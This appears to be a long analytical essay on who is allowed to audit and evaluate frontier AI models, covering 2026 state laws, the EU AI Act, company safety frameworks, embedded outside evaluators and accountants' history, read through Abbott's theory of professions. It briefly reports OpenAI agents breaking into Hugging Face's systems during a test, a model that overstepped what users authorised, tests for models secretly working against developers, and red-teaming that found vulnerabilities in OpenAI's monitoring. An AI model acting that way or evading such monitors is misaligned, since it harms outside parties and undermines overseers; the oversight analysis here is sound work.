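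Licensed accountants still have to register, but the law treats them as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. Following those standards also satisfies the law's rules on the contents of reports, as long as the report covers the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its existing procedures. The agency itself can remove other auditors from the new register. Earlier versions of the bill had no such exception for accountants.

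The accountants gained this position without a general theory of why AI models misbehave. They already had a licence, a code of ethics and a disciplinary board that the legislature recognised. Abbott's emphasis on abstract knowledge fits this case less well than Freidson's view that an occupation has to persuade the state to trust it. But the law lets accountants in on favourable terms without keeping others out, so Abbott could reply that a group with better knowledge might still win most of the work.

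The second law, SB 813, creates a title for examiners with more specialised knowledge. By the start of 2028, the same agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) lets universities and non-profits qualify as well as firms. An AI company may pay for its own assessment at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

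A ban on conditional fees doesn't remove every way a verifier can depend on a developer. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reproduces a report on METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, and relied on a model from the same family as the attackers. METR depended on this access even if OpenAI didn't require a favourable report in return, because without it METR would have had to find the money elsewhere or do a smaller investigation.

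The final SB 813 is much weaker than the bill its author introduced. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the attorney general would originally have designated private bodies to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that fell short. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, so a certificate would have been valuable to the company. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant to such a lawsuit but doesn't decide it, and no company has to hire a verification organisation.

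A later version would have created a seven-member state commission to write safety standards, with seats for the president of the Board of Accountancy and an academic who had researched AI safety. Legislators removed the commission on 24 August. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed the change but still thought it was too early for a state scheme. The final law requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It therefore guarantees safety experts a chance to advise on the criteria but does not give them an exclusive right to apply them.

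California now regulates AI auditors but doesn't require AI companies to hire them, while Illinois requires companies to hire an auditor and leaves the choice fairly open. California's register covers audits under California law, so an auditor working only on the Illinois requirement wouldn't need to join it. But a company might still prefer a registered auditor or a licensed accountant, because that choice would be easier to defend if something went wrong.

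### The laws compared

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires no outside audit. Advocates wanted one, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the requirement was dropped, as it was in California. Mondaq, a legal news site, reported in April 2026 that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like the other two state laws on frontier models, it concentrates on severe harms such as help with weapons of mass destruction, and the attorney general enforces it. None of the three laws covers a hiring assistant that shortlists fewer women than men, though New York City has a separate law on bias audits of hiring software.

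The EU's AI Act has two quite different systems. In one, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Articles 91 to 93 let it demand documents, test a model itself, or appoint independent experts to test it. The Commission can then require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Act requires a conformity assessment before a "high-risk" system is sold, to check that the system meets the legal requirements. High-risk systems include hiring software and some medical devices. Notified bodies, which are private or public organisations approved by a national authority, carry out some of these assessments. But providers can do the assessment themselves for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law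 Review reported in July 2026.

| Law | Who must be examined | By whom | Qualification | Who pays | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody, but companies may volunteer | A designated verification organisation | Independence and expertise in AI risk, assessed by a state agency | The company may pay | The law doesn't specify |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody under this law alone. It governs audits connected with other state laws | A registered auditor | Registration, independence and suitable staff, with separate rules for accountants | The law allows reasonable payment | The audited company |
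| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of the most capable models, every year from 2028 | An independent third party | No financial interest in the company, but no particular licence | The company | The company and state officials, with a public summary |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | No outside auditor | None | Not applicable | State officials and the public receive the company's own disclosures |
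| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers the Commission decides to investigate | The Commission or experts it appoints | Independence and expertise for outside experts | The Commission funds its own staff | The Commission |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, before they sell a system | The provider or, for some systems, a notified body | Official approval for notified bodies | The provider | The provider, while authorities learn of notified bodies' certificates |

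None of these laws gives one occupation full control of AI safety. In Illinois, the company decides in its framework how much risk to accept, the auditor checks whether the company complied, and the attorney general punishes violations. AB 1405 excludes unregistered auditors, but members of several occupations can join the register. SB 813 gives verification organisations little more than a right to advise, since companies don't have to consult them. New York leaves the judgment to the company, under state supervision.

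In Europe, outside experts who test a general-purpose model work under the Commission, which is a form of subordination. Notified bodies fully control the certificates that only they may issue, but providers keep control of most other assessments. Of all these laws, only AB 1405 gives a named occupation, accountancy, special terms as an examiner, and none gives ethicists the right to sign anything.

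In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which terms appeared near one another in official documents from 2023 to 2025. In the European documents, the terms most closely tied to other well-connected terms were "conformity assessment" and "notified body". In the American documents, the corresponding terms named areas where people use AI, such as education and employment, and in the Chinese documents they concerned generated content and its labelling. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product that somebody can certify, whereas the United States treats it as a system to improve and China treats it as part of the country's social infrastructure.

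The conclusion about Europe is plausible, but the method makes notified bodies look more powerful than they are. The AI Act follows the form of European product law, so it uses the vocabulary of product certification. A count of neighbouring words can't show that providers are allowed to do most of the assessments themselves. The documents also predate the 2026 American laws, which moved the United States somewhat closer to outside verification.

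President Donald Trump has preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. The external auditor therefore has at most a right to advise, unless customers or investors start to require its approval.

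### Governments as evaluators

Some governments test AI models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department and examines what advanced models can do, including whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. In November 2024 the two bodies, both then under earlier names, published the results of their joint pre-release test of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

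Both institutes depend largely on agreements with companies for early access, so a company can influence what they test and how much time they have. Neither has a general legal power to block a release. The British government's September 2026 update on AI listed no bill on frontier models that might create such a power. The draft Great American AI Act would have the American centre license private verifiers and refer problems to the attorney general, but it would not grant the power to stop a release, which Amodei proposed.

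The AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office more authority. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model and fine the company if it refuses. But companies don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the order may come after millions of people have started using it. Withdrawing a model that anyone can download might achieve little.

These institutes resemble Abbott's avatars. Governments recruited people who knew how to test AI models, many of them from companies and research groups, to work inside the state. Their work then had to follow political as well as scientific priorities. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change narrowed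 the institute's task and moved it further from ethicists' concerns, although no rival occupation had shown that bias was unimportant.

A government institute can still strengthen safety researchers' claim to the task. Its tests give their methods official standing, and its staff can gain experience with models from competing companies. But if the institute becomes the only evaluator that companies and ministers trust, it will be competing with the independent researchers whose methods it uses, and they may find it harder to get access to models.

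### Public and private auditors

Whether governments should certify AI themselves depends partly on what the certifier has to examine. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes, nearly all American. The regimes included the approval of civil aircraft, radio devices and medical software, the audit of company accounts, and cybersecurity checks on nuclear power stations. For each one, the researchers asked who developed the audit method, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

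They also scored each industry on what they called criticality. An industry scores highly if its risks are uncertain and could badly harm outsiders, if a company's claims are expensive to check, and if the auditor needs to see sensitive information. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where criticality was high and a few companies dominated the market. In civil aviation, officials were heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence on security, and officials supervised the auditors.

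Stein and colleagues think public auditors have an advantage when independence matters most. They don't rely on the company for their next contract, and the law can give them security clearances and a right to enter the company's premises. Private auditors can usually hire faster and develop specialised skills. They are also useful when there are too many products for officials to examine individually. But private auditors have a reason to be lenient if the company selects them, because they want to be hired again.

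For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests of critical risks that need access to a model's internal workings or to sensitive information, such as how a model might help someone build a weapon. Under public supervision, private auditors could examine a company's governance and security, and run tests that only require sending questions to a model and reading its answers. A public body covering the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees. On this view, a private compliance audit like the one in Illinois is reasonable but wouldn't replace government tests of the models.

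The evidence for this division is limited. Stein and colleagues describe who audits what but don't measure how well any of the nine regimes works. They assume a regime will work if its auditors have the qualities its risks call for. Some of their measures are crude. They estimate public concern about an industry from the number of Google News results, and how rare auditors' skills are from their salaries. They classify nuclear energy as highly concentrated because it scores 1,500 on a standard index of market concentration, a level American competition authorities would call moderate.

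Aviation certification, the model for both Amodei's proposal and part of this recommendation, is also less clearly public than it looks, because the Federal Aviation Administration has long let employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the work on its behalf. Boeing's employees did so for the 737 MAX. Two of those planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Officials may be formally responsible for every step and still depend on the company's knowledge to carry it out, and an AI regulator could easily end up in the same position.

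Stein and colleagues start from the characteristics of a risk and work out which auditor suits it. Abbott would probably also question the direction of that explanation, asking which groups had fought for the work and whether the winners had shaped how people saw the risk. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that history and politics influence these regimes, but nine cases are too few to separate those influences from the effect of the risks themselves.

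### Ethics guidance in the insurance industry

*Solving AI ethics?* (Gamerdinger and Willers, 2025) shows how one group can gain from rules that don't appear to favour anyone. It follows the EU's attempt to turn general principles of AI ethics into practical guidance. Two expert groups, the European Group on Ethics and the High-Level Expert Group on AI, provided the early principles. Experts in particular industries then negotiated what the principles meant for their own work. Gamerdinger and Willers traced these negotiations in European insurance, using interviews and internal documents.

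Abstract principles are hard to apply to insurance because insurers make money by treating customers differently. An insurer charges a new driver more than an experienced one, and most people accept this. If software finds that people in a certain neighbourhood make more claims, charging them more may be accurate but may also penalise people for being poor. The principle that AI should be fair is too general to determine which of these prices is acceptable. Whoever decides has to know enough about both ethics and insurance, or at least persuade others that they do.

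Gamerdinger and Willers found that the process empowered "a professional group with recognised claims to hybrid expertise", meaning one that could claim both technical and ethical knowledge. The group helped to settle what ethical AI meant in insurance and strengthened its own position in the industry. The description fits actuaries best, though this is an inference. Actuaries calculate insurance risks and prices, and EU law already requires every insurer to have an actuarial function. They could present fairness in automated pricing as an extension of work they already did.

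Abbott would call this reduction. The ethicists who had helped raise the question of fairness were no longer the obvious people to answer it. Gamerdinger and Willers call this instrumentalisation "from below", because members of the industry, rather than politicians, used the ethics process for their own purposes. Those members need not have acted in bad faith. Someone who prices insurance might sincerely believe that fairness is mostly a question of pricing, and might also know more about pricing than anyone else in the room.

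We can't tell from one industry how often this happens, and insurance is unusual in having a well-established profession so close to the new task. In a hospital or a school, several occupations might have equally good claims. But wherever a law requires AI to be "fair" or "safe" and leaves the details to experts, the group that writes the details can define the problem in terms of its own knowledge. The legislature may never notice that it has favored one occupation over others.

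## Who judges a model inside the companies

An Illinois auditor can report that an AI company broke its own safety rules but can't write better ones. At OpenAI and Anthropic, employees draft the rules, run most of the tests and decide whether to release a model.

### OpenAI's path from test to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI closely tracks a dangerous ability only if the harm would be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The harm from a hiring assistant that shortlists too few women isn't severe enough to count, so this framework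 would give nobody at OpenAI a reason to hold the assistant back. OpenAI can also change the list. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced this version, the company said it would handle the risk of AI persuasion outside the framework, partly by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning.

Each area has two thresholds: High, for models that could significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical, for models that could create a new kind of danger. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI's staff choose or design the tests and run them during development and before release.

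OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several departments, approves the company's account of each danger and recommends safeguards. Top management can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The group therefore has what Abbott would call a right to advise, even though its members work for the company. The framework's description of the group doesn't reserve places for any occupation.

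Since GPT-4, outsiders have tested some models before release. For GPT-5, teams from other organisations used their own methods to look for deception and skill at cyberattacks, among other things. OpenAI describes their work as a supplement to its own evaluations. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports on the tests and safeguards. By then the company has already decided to release the model, and its own staff may have been using it for some time. In its November 2026 post on managing risk, OpenAI treats internal use as a separate stage between research and release, with its own alignment tests and monitoring.

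A system card gives the outcome of this process but not necessarily the arguments behind it. If management rejected a recommendation from the advisory group, outsiders might learn of it only from a leak. They also can't always tell who does the testing. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI insisted that the team still existed. OpenAI publishes more for regulators in its Frontier Governance Framework, but still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

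### Anthropic's reports and their reviewers

Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the October 2024 version, staff reported on whether a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, and other internal teams commented. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who manages the policy, then decided whether to proceed. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, relies heavily on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic argues that the risks from its models are acceptable.

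Outsiders see more of the reasoning in these reports than in most system cards, because METR reviews parts of the reports. For a pilot report in 2025, METR read the full text, interviewed key employees, and saw a draft critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety work. For the February 2026 report, METR read a draft internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions from METR, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

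In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall level of risk. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

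This criticism appeared more than two months after the report's February date. METR published its reviews of two sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. Some outside work arrives sooner. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 under 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model. A hospital choosing a model in late September could have read that assessment but would have waited weeks for METR's opinion of Anthropic's wider argument.

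### Three decisions in 2026

In early August, OpenAI began to suspect that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. That month it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It also suspended much of its work on Astra until the work could meet a stricter security standard. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese as saying staff couldn't proceed for "as long as it takes".

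On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first Critical model. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber abilities.

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. But OpenAI also wrote the standard, so it could decide when the halt ended. Classing Astra as Critical was still a damaging admission, and a less scrupulous company might have found a reason to class the model as High instead. An outside examiner might have agreed with every step, but the framework did not require anyone outside OpenAI to agree.

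OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later that month, giving up a planned October release, because its staff found that the model did not reliably keep to what its users had authorised. The framework's three tracked areas mostly concern what a model can do, whereas this fault was in what it tended to do. Shelving the model is good evidence that a company can act against its immediate commercial interest, but it doesn't show how close the decision was, or whether models OpenAI had already released would have passed the same tests.

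Anthropic changed the rule itself when version 3.0 of its policy dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the October 2024 version, the board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. Management therefore couldn't change the rule alone, but no regulator or evaluator had a vote.

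A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops and a careless one continues, the pause may do little for safety and leave the careless company with the most capable model. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But competition makes a promise to pause hard to keep, which is when the promise is most useful. A company that judges its own lead also has considerable freedom to decide when the promise applies.

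Established professions also write many of their own rules, but usually for all their members at once. An accountant who finds an auditing standard inconvenient can lobby to change it, but can't rewrite it halfway through an audit. OpenAI and Anthropic each write rules mainly for themselves, so either can change its rules without the agreement of other companies.

### The inquiries into the Hugging Face incident

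In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face's computer systems during a test. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI models, investigated and published reports on 26 August, the day OpenAI released its own.

Neither group had a legal right to investigate. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says METR was brought in, and METR lists the inquiry as a partnership for which it accepted no payment. METR needed OpenAI's cooperation to study the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. An OpenAI employee, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for both outside groups. The groups could publish their own accounts, but the company under investigation controlled much of the evidence.

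In October OpenAI fired Korbak and two other employees who had worked on safety. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI said they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Korbak and another of the three, Mikita Balesni, believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. If he is right, evaluators have lost a source of information that no contract can easily replace. But a company also has to stop staff from leaking secrets, and the published accounts don't make clear whether that is why OpenAI fired the three.

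### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". The White House accord later that month also called for outside auditors. An evaluator who works inside a company can follow a model through training and ask why a test was dropped, while one who receives a finished model may never learn the test existed.

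The negotiations were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. On 15 October, Anthropic announced better terms for METR. Six METR researchers received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk staff, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

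METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic plans three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest, where it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture is also an evaluator, although it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

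According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares its scheme to the way regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is flattering to Anthropic, because a bank examiner works for the state and the bank can't choose or remove her, whereas Anthropic selected METR and decided which subjects METR couldn't see.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine. The table compares the four with two of Anthropic's evaluators.

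| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to that of the company's own risk staff | Its findings, without approval but with narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Enough for a narrow review | Findings that Anthropic approves |
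| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Selected models, records and staff, for four months | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR, at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring meant to catch it | Versions of the model and records from that run | Its findings, after redaction |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Whatever OpenAI agrees the work needs | Its findings, after redaction |
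| Goodfire, at OpenAI | A model's internal workings during training | Researchers placed inside the company | Lessons from work done mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The four agreements give less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the evaluators seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, its evaluators must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

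*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that his team had skipped a test, for example, Apollo could look for a gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but it couldn't repeat what the engineer said.

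Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. That right is valuable because it at least lets readers distinguish a clean result from an unanswered question. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also deal with disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Mowshowitz, the blogger known as thezvi, seems right to say that people should welcome the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but should also say clearly that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

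### Advisers more than partners

Most of these arrangements resemble Abbott's right to advise. The evaluator investigates and reports, and the company decides what to release. METR has an unusually strong version of this right at Anthropic, since it can publish criticism the company would prefer to suppress. SecureBio is closer to a subordinate because Anthropic must approve what it publishes. Goodfire, whose main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, is also closer to a subordinate.

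OpenAI and METR divide the task of judging a model to a small extent. OpenAI selects the training run and agrees to the access METR gets, but METR sets its own priorities within those limits. In a real division, METR would supply a part of the verdict that OpenAI couldn't supply itself. For example, OpenAI might be unable to use a model internally until METR had confirmed that the monitoring worked.

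The clearest sign of a change would be an evaluator stopping a release that management wanted. Other signs would be a contract that required the evaluator's consent, or hospitals and insurers asking for METR's opinion before the company's. More evaluators, longer reports and bigger offices would be weaker evidence, because a company can still ignore the advice it receives. The outcome of a company's attempt to end an evaluator's access after a hostile report would also be informative.

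METR's researchers and the companies' own safety researchers have much the same skills, and people move between the two kinds of employer. The contest is therefore partly between employers rather than occupations, and Abbott's theory doesn't handle that well. Safety researchers as a group could gain influence over releases even if METR never did, provided company managers began to defer to their own safety staff.

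### Temporary claims in an eye hospital

Contracts record only the access that companies agree to give, but a researcher who watches people at work over a long period can also find claims that nobody has agreed to. For the ethnography *Scripted Secondments*, Spencer studied AI development for 13 months at an elite teaching hospital in China, which he calls Southern Eye Hospital. To complete AI projects, medical trainees there claimed tasks and authority that normally belonged to more senior doctors.

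The trainees followed a script when working with patients, meant to keep the senior doctors from noticing, rather than asking those doctors to give up any authority. A trainee might, for instance, present an extra request to a patient as though it were ordinary care. Spencer calls this a scripted secondment, because the trainee in effect borrows a senior role for a while. The claims were temporary and covert, so the projects could go ahead without open conflict.

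This is harder to see than the workplace assimilation Abbott describes, in which a nurse gradually learns a doctor's work and keeps doing it. The hospital's formal ranks could look the same before and after an AI project even if trainees had exercised a senior doctor's authority during it. Counting complaints would not reveal such episodes either. Spencer's findings also suggest that a researcher who studies only how doctors use a finished AI tool will start too late.

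Something comparable could happen inside an AI company. A junior engineer who chooses which failures to show an evaluator briefly decides what the company discloses, although his job may not give him that authority. OpenAI's list of approved employees makes such informal exchanges harder. The comparison has limits, because Spencer studied one hospital and one profession's internal hierarchy, and his trainees weren't certifying anything as safe. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are also a secondment that both sides publicly agreed to. But Apollo's role there might resemble the trainees' borrowed authority in that it can end with the project.

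### The argument over self-assessment

The companies' best claim to judge their own models is that they know them well. Their staff chose the training data, watched earlier versions fail and can examine records that outsiders may not know exist. But familiarity can make a weakness harder to notice. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities. They needed OpenAI's help, so the episode supports combining insiders' and outsiders' knowledge more than replacing the company's staff.

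Speed also favours insiders, because a company may change a model several times while an outsider is still writing a report on the first version. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose combining periodic deep reviews with automatic monitoring and new reviews after major changes, and withdrawing a finding when its assumptions no longer hold. This would help but would need nearly permanent access. Speed isn't always an advantage, however, since the right treatment may be to wait.

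The companies also have secrets to protect. Anthropic says that some details of its safety work could help malicious people, and that others are commercially sensitive. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that the same details can be relevant to a model's risks. Brundage and colleagues argue that because companies can't publish everything, the public needs trustworthy experts who can examine the confidential evidence and publish a conclusion. An especially sensitive file could go to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises. This is a good answer to the fear of leaks, but readers still have to trust the auditor about evidence they can't see.

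Only the company can pay for many of the remedies. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in compute overhead. An evaluator can recommend such a system without having to supply the computing power. That is a stronger reason to let managers decide how to fix a problem than to let them decide whether one exists.

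The main objection to self-assessment is the conflict of interest. A company that fails its own model loses sales and may lose its lead. Brundage and colleagues say that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given what has happened in other industries. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The companies can point to GPT-6.1 Astra and argue that a disaster would cost them far more than a delay. But a manager may still accept a small chance of a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

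Outside evaluators also have a conflict of interest, since the companies decide who gets access. METR lists all its assessments of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from March 2023 to September 2026 as partnerships. The assessments it did without a company's involvement were of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. An evaluator who wants to study the next model from OpenAI or Anthropic therefore has a reason not to offend the company. METR publicly rejected part of Anthropic's argument in May and got much deeper access in October, which is evidence against the view that companies always shut out their critics. But this one case doesn't show how many critics never got access.

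Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, which differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust. At the first level, which they consider the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, she sees more private information and examines the organisation as a whole. She could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and they don't think the third or fourth is feasible yet.

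The paper's many contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which now work inside OpenAI. If companies and governments accepted its proposals, these organisations would gain work and authority. Abbott would call this a claim to a task, supported by an account of the problem that makes the claimants' skills necessary. The claim may still be right, and its authors acknowledge how much an audit can't yet establish. But a reader who discounts OpenAI's opinion of its own models because OpenAI stands to gain has similar reason to be somewhat sceptical of this claim.

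## Accountants, specialist evaluators and the market for audits

Accountants have been claiming new kinds of audit since the nineteenth century. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, recall that founders of the firms now called Deloitte and PwC helped to write Britain's Regulation of Railways Act 1868. The act required a form of double-entry accounts in which their firms specialised, and they became major railway auditors. These firms, EY and KPMG are now known as the Big Four, and in 2017 they worked for 497 of the 500 companies in the S&P 500 index. Accountants' later attempts to move beyond company accounts have had mixed results.

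### Accountants in new fields

Accountants are not trained to judge whether a factory's waste will poison a river. In *Expertise and the Construction of Relevance* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power used Abbott's theory to examine how they could still claim a part in environmental audit. Their rivals, who included scientists, engineers and environmental consultants, knew far more about pollution. The accountants' best argument was that an audit should mainly examine how a company manages its effects on the environment, including who is responsible and what records they keep. Accountants already know how to check a management system, and they can hire chemists for the rest.

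Abbott would call this "reduction", and it would make the chemist a subordinate. Power's essay explains how accountants made their skills seem relevant, but not how much work they won. Accountants helped to redefine the task by promoting audits of management systems, but they lost most of the certification work to others. Thousands of companies adopted ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, and they mostly went to specialised certification bodies for the certificate.

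In 1997 the American and Canadian institutes of accountants launched WebTrust, a seal for online shops. Many people were afraid to type a credit card number into a website, and the institutes expected an accountant's examination of the shop to reassure them. Competitors such as TRUSTe and the Better Business Bureau offered simpler seals. Yves Gendron and Michael Barrett studied the project through interviews and documents in *Professionalization in Action* (2004) and found that the accountants failed to build much support for the seal and kept changing the service in search of a market. Shoppers may have trusted accountants to check a company's books without seeing why an accountant should vouch for a website.

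One version of WebTrust did succeed, the audit of companies that issue the digital certificates browsers use to confirm that they have reached a genuine site. Browser makers began to require these companies to pass a WebTrust audit or a European equivalent. A certificate issuer that browsers don't recognise has almost nothing to sell, so it has to buy one of these audits. Online shops, by contrast, could ignore the original WebTrust seal and lose few customers.

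Accountants have done better with sustainability reports, in which companies describe matters such as their emissions and working conditions. Their rivals include engineering firms, certification bodies and specialist consultants. *Assurance on Sustainability Reports* (Simnett, Vanstraelen and Chua, 2009) studied 2,113 companies in 31 countries that published such reports between 2002 and 2004. Companies with a greater need to appear credible were more likely to pay for assurance, and whether they chose an accountant varied with their country's legal and business traditions. Later surveys by the International Federation of Accountants found that accounting firms and their affiliates did between half and two-thirds of this work worldwide from 2019 to 2021, though other providers did most of it in the United States.

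A count of contracts doesn't show who does the work inside an accounting firm. For *The Case of Sustainability Assurance* (2011), Brendan O'Dwyer interviewed people developing this service in large accounting firms. The firms employed specialists from other fields alongside accountants, and the two groups had to experiment because financial audit methods didn't always suit the material. An accounting firm can therefore win contracts for a new kind of audit without accountants as an occupation gaining control of the work. The same would be true if a Big Four firm hired AI safety researchers and issued their reports under its own name.

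### Who audits the online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act created compulsory demand for audits, which WebTrust's original seal had lacked. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers all their duties under the act, including assessing how their services might spread illegal content or harm democratic debate.

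Before the first audits appeared, Terzis and colleagues examined the rules, companies' comments on them and the services auditors were advertising. They described three possible outcomes. The Big Four might absorb the start-ups that test algorithms, then run the new audits much like their old ones. Start-ups might win the work but remain dependent on venture capital. Universities and non-profits could instead set the methods, with no financial tie to the companies they audited. Terzis and colleagues thought the rules favoured the traditional auditors.

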